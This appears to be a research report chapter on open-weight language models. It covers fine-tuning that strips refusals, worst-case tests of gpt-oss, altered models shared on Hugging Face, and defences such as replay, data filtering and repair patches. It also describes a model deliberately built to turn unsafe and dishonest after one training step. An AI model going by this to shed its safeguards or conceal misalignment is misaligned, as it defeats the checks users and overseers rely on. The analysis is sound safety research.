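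## Deliberate removal of safety training

Some people deliberately train or edit a model further to make it stop refusing. This is called safety removal, and anyone who has the weights can attempt it. The developer can't take the weights back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because copies that people had already downloaded would keep working.

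### Findings since 2023

In 2023, several research groups, including Qi and colleagues, who also ran the early tests with harmless data, showed that a small amount of further training could undo the refusals of open-weight models. Other groups have since repeated this on newer models, including some with safety training designed to resist removal. Casper and colleagues conclude from this work that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Standard safety methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile training. The best resistant methods last for several hundred steps in independent tests.

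Current models do no better. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes 2026 tests in which researchers altered 21 popular open-weight models so that all of them bypassed their safety protections. That count alone doesn't show whether some models took more effort to alter than others, which one would need to know to compare safety recipes.

Resistance to trick prompts is separate from resistance to the removal of safety training. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. The six tests behind Ai2's safety score also use only prompts, so a high score for Tülu 3 or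 Olmo 3 doesn't show whether the model would stay safe if somebody changed its weights.

### Removing a refusal and adding a capability

Removing a model's refusals gives it no new abilities. If the model knows little chemistry, it will answer a request for a nerve agent with a useless recipe. Teaching it the chemistry would be a different and usually harder job.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues call the difference in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and an altered one the "safety gap". They measured it in biochemistry and cybersecurity for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that it widens as models get larger. Two models with the same unsafe rate can therefore pose very different risks once their refusals are removed. By this measure, removing the safeguards from a 7B Olmo model would add less dangerous capability than removing them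 from a much larger model.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss-120b. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal rate describes only the model as released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous a capable adversary could make it. The assumed adversary has technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

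The researchers first made a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and the results differed greatly between the two fields.

| Test area | Released model | After removal and extra training | Compared with OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Refused, so scored 0 | Above the human expert baseline | Lower |
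| Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Seldom refused | Still below human experts | Lower |
| Hacking competition problems, professional level | Never refused | Slightly better, within the margin of error | Lower |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Never refused | No successes without hints | Also none |

In biology, much of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing. It had scored 0 on the written questions because it refused to answer, not because it lacked the knowledge. In cybersecurity there were no refusals to remove, and extra training added little. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the remaining failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

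Refusal rates alone would have been misleading. By that measure, this model would have looked safest in biology, where removing its safety training made the largest difference, and least safe in cybersecurity, where the model could do little damage anyway.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below "High", its threshold for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. The altered gpt-oss beat it by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two performed about equally well.

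The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with three other open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable in biology, often by a small margin. On most of the tests, at least one other open model already came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. The researchers had not given the other models the same extra training, so the comparison understates what an adversary could do with them. This means gpt-oss probably added less to the capabilities already available from open models than the gaps suggest.

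Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. In the conference version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) describe the net new harm from the release as limited.

That judgement covered one model in the summer of 2025 and came from the company that wanted to release it. The cybersecurity half quickly became outdated as a guide to open models in general. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

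Two months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own and that its developer had released it without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of that developer, but the US government's AI testing centre also rated the model's cyber capabilities highly. Missing refusals matter much more in a model like GLM-5.3 than in gpt-oss, where removing them gave an attacker almost no additional cyber capability.

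### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar assessment of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The American company was not releasing the most capable models in the world, so it mainly asked whether publishing these weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It used three kinds of test:

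- Its own staff tested dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, direct requests for harmful content, and misuse of the models as agents. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and sound. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.
- Four outside organizations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
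- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This standard gets looser whenever somebody else publishes a more dangerous model. Once GLM-5.3 is available, a new model with equal hacking ability adds little risk by comparison, even if both are dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add a small amount of risk and together reach a high level, so developers should also consider absolute risk. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that staying behind the most dangerous open models is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

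Few developers report tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families, as of October 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation described how the model behaved after tampering. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

### How common altered models are

People who want a model without refusals can often download a copy that someone else has altered. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer, reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models of a single altered type in May, up from about 600 in 2024. The two 2026 counts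 cover different sets of tags, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth from May to July. The tenfold rise since 2024 is better evidence that the practice has spread.

These figures may be too high or too low. One original model can have many altered copies, so 6,500 entries do not mean 6,500 different models. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count misses untagged altered models, and a tag doesn't guarantee that removal succeeded. One altered model still refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, according to its maker.

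Removing safety training can also make a model measurably worse at other tasks, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, which says the effect on the largest models is uncertain. OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss kept its general abilities, but OpenAI's own experts made it using the company's training software. A typical shared copy may well be worse.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or write malicious code. A model that has only lost its refusals doesn't clearly fall under this rule, and makers of tools for removing safeguards point out that an altered model won't necessarily be used for harm. In October 2026 the site removed a model whose name advertised offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available. The company did not explain the difference. Alan Woodward,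 a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told him that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone is a different matter.

### Does publishing safety data make removal easier?

Ai2 publishes the examples that teach its models to refuse. A critic could argue that this helps people who want to undo the training. The argument needs four premises:

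1. From the data, an attacker can learn something about the model's refusals that would be hard to learn from the weights.
2. This knowledge makes removal cheaper or more thorough.
3. The advantage is large enough that some people remove a model's safety training who otherwise would not have done so.
4. The resulting harm outweighs what defenders gain from the data.

The first premise is plausible. Anyone can see from the Ai2 files which kinds of request the developers covered and how many examples they used. But withholding the data would not keep all of it secret, since Barbero and colleagues recovered training examples from OLMo 2's weights. They did not check how many of those examples concerned safety, so the premise has been only partly tested.

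There seems to be no published test of the second premise. A test would need two equally skilled teams working on the same fully open model, with only one able to see the safety data. If the team with the data reached the same unsafe rate with much less time and money, the premise would be true for that model. The researchers could publish how much time and money each team spent without publishing the methods.

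With a full recipe, outsiders can repeat the post-training without the safety datasets, which they cannot do for a model whose data are private. But in an experiment close to this case, Lambert and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 model without those datasets, and it still refused many harmful requests.

Defenders of openness reply to the third premise that models with undisclosed data lose their refusals too. The gpt-oss study is weaker support for this claim than it appears, because the people who removed the refusals worked at OpenAI and could presumably consult its unpublished safety data. The Waterloo tests are better evidence, because outsiders did the work and most popular open-weight models come from developers who keep their safety data private. The thousands of shared copies also support the claim.

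The reply shows that attackers don't need the data, but the data could still save them some effort, depending on how hard removal is without it. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a model that resists thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning might resist for only minutes, at a cost to the attacker of tens of dollars. If so, the published data can save an attacker very little money, and people who download an altered copy save nothing. The third premise therefore looks weak for current models, although nobody has tested how many people would be deterred.

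Casper and colleagues leave open whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data holds attackers back. This difficulty probably matters more for adding capabilities than for removing refusals, because a collection of refusals contains no specialist expertise. Wallace and colleagues built some of their biology data with specialists, and they think the work required more expertise than a novice would have.

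Assessing the fourth premise requires weighing harm against benefit, and only the benefit has documented examples. Goodfire traced part of Olmo's increased compliance to particular published preference pairs. Blank and colleagues retrained on the Olmo 3 data and found why the model had become more willing to abandon correct answers. Neither could have done this with the weights alone. Casper and colleagues argue that a science of managing these risks needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as open weights. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the Waterloo researchers, defends open-weight models as essential to research and accountability, despite her team's findings. The Goodfire and Blank cases show that defenders can use published data to diagnose faults, but nobody has measured whether the diagnoses reduce misuse.

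Attackers can make a model stop refusing if they have its weights, but defenders need the safety data to find out which examples made it refuse and why it fails on some requests. Publishing the weights while withholding that data therefore hinders defenders more than attackers, at least while refusals are easy to remove. If training designed to resist removal ever made it slow and expensive, a shortcut found in the data would be much more valuable, and developers would have good reason to test whether the data provides one before publishing it.

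## Ways to make safety behaviour last

How to make safety behaviour last depends on who fine-tunes the model and why. A clinic that fine-tunes an open model on medical questions wants it to keep refusing harmful requests and is willing to adjust its training to achieve this. Somebody who wants a model without refusals won't cooperate, so any protection has to be in the weights before they download them. A method that works well for the clinic may therefore do nothing against deliberate removal. A company that finds its fine-tuned model has become less safe wants to repair it without losing the gains from fine-tuning.

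### Replay during fine-tuning

The clinic's simplest option is replay, which means mixing earlier safety examples into the new training data. The mixing ratio $r$ is the share of safety examples in the mix. With $r = 0.1$, a run of 10,000 examples contains 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 medical ones. The training then minimizes, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{r}{1-r}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}$$

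where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on examples of that kind. At $r = 0.1$ the safety loss has a weight of about 0.11, and at $r = 0.3$ about 0.43.

The developer's own safety data would be the obvious examples to replay, but most developers keep them private. Fang and colleagues therefore have the model write substitutes, in a method they call GR-SAP:

1. They ask the model to write requests on a list of safety topics and then to answer them.
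2. They discard requests that are garbled, trivial, repetitive or off the topic.
3. A judge model looks for unsafe answers, which they replace with safe ones.
4. They mix the result into the fine-tuning data at a ratio of 0.1, using equal numbers of replaced and unchanged answers where they have enough of both.

Four models were fine-tuned on five harmless tasks, three times each. Only OLMo 2 had public training data, so it was the only model on which the original safety examples could also be replayed. The table gives average unsafe rates.

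| Safety examples mixed in | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before fine-tuning) | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Original data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| Written by the model itself | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |
| Aegis (public dataset) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public dataset) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |

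With the original data replayed, OLMo 2 ended up exactly as safe as it had started. This is encouraging but a weak test, because without replay its unsafe rate had risen by only a third of a percentage point. OLMo 2 13B would be a better subject, because its unsafe rate rose to at least 24 per cent after training on GSM8K in Cao and colleagues' experiment, and its data are also public.

The other three models were safer after fine-tuning than before, so replay did more than preserve their existing safety behaviour. For Llama 3, the replaced answers account for nearly all of the improvement. When Fang and colleagues replayed Llama's own answers unchanged, the unsafe rate was 5.91 per cent, hardly better than with no replay. Dropping the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99 per cent, and replacing them lowered it to 0.58 per cent. Replaying a model's own answers preserves its unsafe behaviour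 as well as its safe behaviour. OLMo 2 had little unsafe behaviour to preserve, and replaying its answers unchanged worked almost as well as using the corrected set, with an unsafe rate of 0.55 per cent.

More replay did not always make the model safer. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, Llama's unsafe rate after GSM8K training was 0.9 per cent at a replay ratio of 0.1 but 8.1 per cent near 0.3. Fang and colleagues suspect that large amounts of generated data add noise. The replaced answers may also run out, because usually fewer than a tenth of the generated answers are unsafe. At higher ratios, more of the replayed examples would then be Llama's ordinary answers, which barely helped. Raising the ratio while keeping the share of replaced answers constant would separate the two explanations.

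Replay usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than one percentage point. Mistral's accuracy dropped more, from 82.4 to 73.1 per cent on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, and from 56.9 to 52.7 per cent on MedQA. The study measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so some of the low unsafe rates could come from models that refuse too much.

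### Why a public safety dataset can make matters worse

Mixing in BeaverTails made OLMo 2's unsafe rate about fifteen times as high as it was with nothing mixed in. Fang and colleagues attribute this to low-quality or noisy examples that nobody has properly checked.

The name "safety dataset" makes this mistake easy, because a dataset can be called that when its requests are about harm, even if many of its answers are bad ones that a judge model should learn to recognize. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used harmful examples from BeaverTails to make a model unsafe on purpose. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis 2.0 as a labelled mixture of safe and unsafe answers. SFT trains a model to imitate whatever answers it is given, so a few wrong or lenient labels are enough to teach some compliance with harmful requests.

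The effect also depends on the model. The Aegis dataset raised the unsafe rate of OLMo 2, which was already very safe, but cut Mistral's by more than two thirds. The dataset seems to pull every model towards the safety standard of its own answers, which helps most models below that standard but weakens those already above it. If so, Ai2's safety files could also weaken a stricter model from another developer. People who fine-tune an Ai2 model can avoid this problem by replaying the examples it was trained on.

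### Constraining what fine-tuning can change

Asif and Amiri preserve refusal without any safety examples in the fine-tuning data. Their method, RefusalGuard, freezes the weights and trains small edits to the model's internal activity instead. Beforehand, they estimate a few directions in that activity that go with refusal in the original model. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P\delta\rVert^2$$

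where $\delta$ is an edit, $P\delta$ is the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalize that part. The edits can still move freely in all other directions to learn the task.

These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after benign fine-tuning, with unsafe rates on AdvBench.

| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe rate, LoRA | Unsafe rate, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
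|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Losing about two points of accuracy seems acceptable for such a large gain in safety, but the size of the gain is doubtful. Cao and colleagues also trained this model with ordinary LoRA on GSM8K and MedQA, and got unsafe rates of 0.3 and 1.0 per cent on similar requests. If ordinary LoRA training can do so little harm to safety, a clinic might do as well by training more gently. Nobody seems to have compared RefusalGuard with replay on the same model and data.

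### Training models to resist removal

Replay and RefusalGuard work only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use them. Developers have tried to build resistance into the weights to protect a model from people who want to remove its refusals. One well-known method, TAR, simulates hostile fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards still work afterwards.

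O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that two other groups re-tested TAR and found it poor at resisting fine-tuning, and that it made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left it out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. Bakman and colleagues cite a re-test that found several defences of this kind similarly weak. A simulated attack can represent only some of the ways people might train a model, so a defence that resists those may fail against others.

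O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which an earlier comparison had ranked best at resisting changes to the weights. It trains the model so that harmful topics produce scrambled internal activity. Without tampering, it suppressed dangerous knowledge well, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model, even on harmless text. This would make sense if the method mostly hides knowledge that the weights still contain.

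### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* builds on the idea that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To filter the text, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which caught 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. In the stricter version, which took less compute, the researchers deleted everything flagged. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it classed as harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent.

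The researchers measured what the models knew with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to dangerous work. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so that it cannot compare the options.

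On the version with separate ratings, the filtered models scored no better than chance, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. They still lacked most of the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge.

The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, but the whole filtering run seems to have taken a larger share of machine time. It ran for a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or nearly 2,900 GPU-hours, while Tice and colleagues put pretraining a model of this size at about 20,000. The blocklist search runs on ordinary processors, which may explain the difference. Filtering has to come before pretraining, so a group that starts from somebody else's base model can't use the method. A group that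 does use it has to pay for pretraining, which is the larger expense. At the hourly price used earlier for Tülu 3, 20,000 GPU-hours cost about $40,000, against $1,700 for the final post-training runs of Tülu 3 8B.

Filtering keeps a model ignorant of dangerous information, which is different from teaching it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues did no chat training, so their models had no refusals to lose. Filtering can help where harm depends on specialist knowledge, but a model needs none to write a threatening letter. A filtered model can also use dangerous information in a text that somebody gives it, although the researchers note that this person could usually read the text without the model's help. Adding circuit breaking partly addressed this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack in the study. The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, which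 brought no clear benefit and often raised its scores.

### Can a model learn harm from harmless data?

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that even perfect filtering would not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful answers. To show this, they built a world of invented medical facts. The training text may state that drug B leads to heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects. Only the reverse question, which drug would cause heart failure, counts as harmful.

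They removed every harmful example from the pretraining text of a small model and then trained it to refuse. After benign fine-tuning, it still gave harmful answers 43 per cent of the time, because it had learned the facts in the permitted direction and could use them in reverse. Removing the side effects from the text as well brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent.

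This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter deliberately removed too much, including most of the surrounding subject. The removed text made up less than a tenth of the documents and mattered little for other subjects. In the artificial world, however, harmless and harmful questions depend on the same facts. Filtering therefore removes more useful knowledge when a dangerous subject overlaps more with useful ones, and chemistry or programming could be harder to separate than biological weapons.

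They instead propose inserting a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, after about every hundred words of pretraining text. The model learns to judge text as it writes and to stop when the verdict is "Unsafe". They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way, then applied SFT on part of the Tülu 3 data with the same verdicts added. Its unsafe rate was 0 per cent after harmless fine-tuning and 7 per cent after hostile fine-tuning.

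Those figures assume that a company runs both the fine-tuning and the finished model on its own servers. The company could then mix about 30 of the original SFT examples into each customer's data, a very small amount of replay, and add a marker that prompts the model to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, the rates were 21 and 80 per cent. Nobody can impose the measures on people who download the weights, so the method offers open models little protection against deliberate removal.

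### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

Alignment Pretraining, which Tice and colleagues published in January 2026, adds text instead of removing it. The researchers used language models to write stories, articles and papers in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These made up about 1 per cent of the pretraining tokens. The researchers used the test described earlier, in which the model chooses between two actions.

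| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the added text | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These are rates for the base models. After post-training, the rates were 34 per cent for the model with ordinary pretraining and 9 per cent for the one with the good examples, the two models mentioned earlier. The early difference therefore persisted through training on more than two million further examples. The added text lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Adding it only in the last tenth of pretraining brought most of the benefit, so a developer could start from an existing base model.

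After post-training, however, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that already represents it clearly. If that is right, pretraining text can have a lasting effect opposite to its immediate one, and testing only the base model could mislead a developer.

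The experiment shows that a tendency can last through ordinary post-training, but it involved no attempt to remove the tendency.

### Repairing a model afterwards

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tests a repair method called ESPG on VibeThinker-3B, the small reasoning model from Weibo. The method needs no gradients. In each round, the researchers make 30 copies of the model, add random noise to the weights of each, and have a judge score the answers. They then move the weights towards the noise that scored well:

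$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\,\big[\,g - \lambda\,(w - w_0)\,\big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the current weights, $g$ is the score-weighted average of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The $\lambda$ term pulls the model back towards its original weights $w_0$, which should protect its other skills.

The training set has only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. For harmful prompts, a safe answer counts for three quarters of the score and safe reasoning for one quarter. For harmless prompts, the score depends on how helpful the answer is, and a missing answer always scores zero. During training, the model receives written safety instructions, because a model that never refuses would give the method nothing to reward. The researchers remove these instructions for the final test.

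On 200 harmful prompts with eight responses each, the full-output unsafe rate fell from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent. The older Qwen model that VibeThinker is based on scored 10.5 per cent, so the repair roughly undid the increase. Accuracy on 200 maths problems fell from 93.0 to 92.5 per cent, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the original weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

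The evidence comes from one model and one training run. Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce responses that this judge favours. The researchers had also checked earlier versions on the same 200 prompts, and they have not yet tested for over-refusal.

TRACE, the method of Li and colleagues, produces a reusable safety patch for companies that fine-tune models for customers. The patch is a small set of LoRA weights, which the company trains by alternating between two steps. It trains a copy of the model a little further on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, and then trains the patch to restore refusals in that copy without hurting its performance on harmless tasks. The patch therefore has to work on models with varying degrees of damage. Afterwards, the company adds the same patch to every customer's model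 that was fine-tuned from the same starting model.

Li and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B. After fine-tuning on harmful data, alone or mixed with a useful task, the models gave safe answers to between 1 and 20 per cent of harmful requests. With the patch, they gave safe answers to at least 94 per cent. Task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of that of the unpatched models. A rival method also restored safety in the mixed cases, but in one it cut the model's maths score from 40 to 2 per cent.

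TRACE relies on the company keeping the weights and the patch to itself, and Li and colleagues have not tested it against customers who adapt to the defence. With an open model, anyone who wants an unsafe model can leave the patch off. A patch could still help people who damage a model's refusals by accident. For instance, Ai2 could publish a patch for each of its models for users to add after fine-tuning. Each patch would first need to be tested for over-refusal, since a patch that makes a model refuse more of everything would also score well on harmful requests.

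### What testing from outside cannot guarantee

A buyer might hope to avoid these problems by picking a model whose safety will last. Bakman and colleagues prove that no amount of questioning can identify one with certainty. They call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones. It is robustly aligned, for a given set of training data, if it stays aligned after a single training step on those data, whatever the size of the step. The tester may ask unlimited questions but sees only the answers. The proof assumes a network with more weights than it needs, along with some mild technical conditions, and it runs as follows:

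1. Take any aligned model and write it as a simple network that gives the same answers. Split its last layer into two matrices, so that the layer computes $W_2W_1x$.
2. Choose an invertible matrix $A$ and replace $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$. The product is still $W_2W_1$, so every answer stays the same.
3. A training step changes the two matrices separately, and the size and direction of the changes depend on $A$.
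4. If the layer is wide enough, $A$ contains more free numbers than there are conditions to meet. One can therefore choose it so that a step on the given data produces a forbidden answer.
5. The original and the altered network answer every question identically until that step, so questions cannot tell them apart.

Single numbers can illustrate the third step. One model computes $1 \times 1 \times x$ and another computes $0.1 \times 10 \times x$, so both return the input unchanged. Each then takes one training step towards answering 1.1 when the input is 1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss. The first model's answer moves from 1 to 1.002. The second model's moves from 1 to 1.100, a change 50 times as large. With matrices in place of single numbers, $A$ can control the direction of the change as well as its size.

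A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of surplus weights.

The altered network in the proof is an artificial construction, so Bakman and colleagues also trained real language models to behave well until their next update. Their version of Llama 3.2 3B gave safe answers to 95 per cent of AdvBench's harmful requests before an update, and to 9 per cent after one training step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55 to 6 per cent, because the researchers had trained it to answer dishonestly after an update. The ordinary Llama model hardly changed after the same step.

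This fragility was built in on purpose, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that normal training produces it. Their theorem rules out a guarantee, but a good test result can still be useful evidence about a model that nobody has deliberately made fragile.

The theorem also leaves several kinds of checking open. People who fine-tune a model can test the resulting version, since the theorem concerns only predictions made before the update. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a copy and test it, although a good result covers only the data they tried. The rigged Llama model, for example, still gave safe answers to 92 per cent of the AdvBench requests after a step on GSM8K instead of Alpaca. Inspecting the weights may also help, because a model rigged like the one in the proof could have unusually large and small numbers in neighbouring matrices.

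With a fully open release, a cautious user can retrain the model from the published data and code. The retrained copy cannot contain a trap that the developer set by tampering with the weights or by using a training method missing from the published code. A trap in the data would survive retraining, but the user can at least search the data for it.
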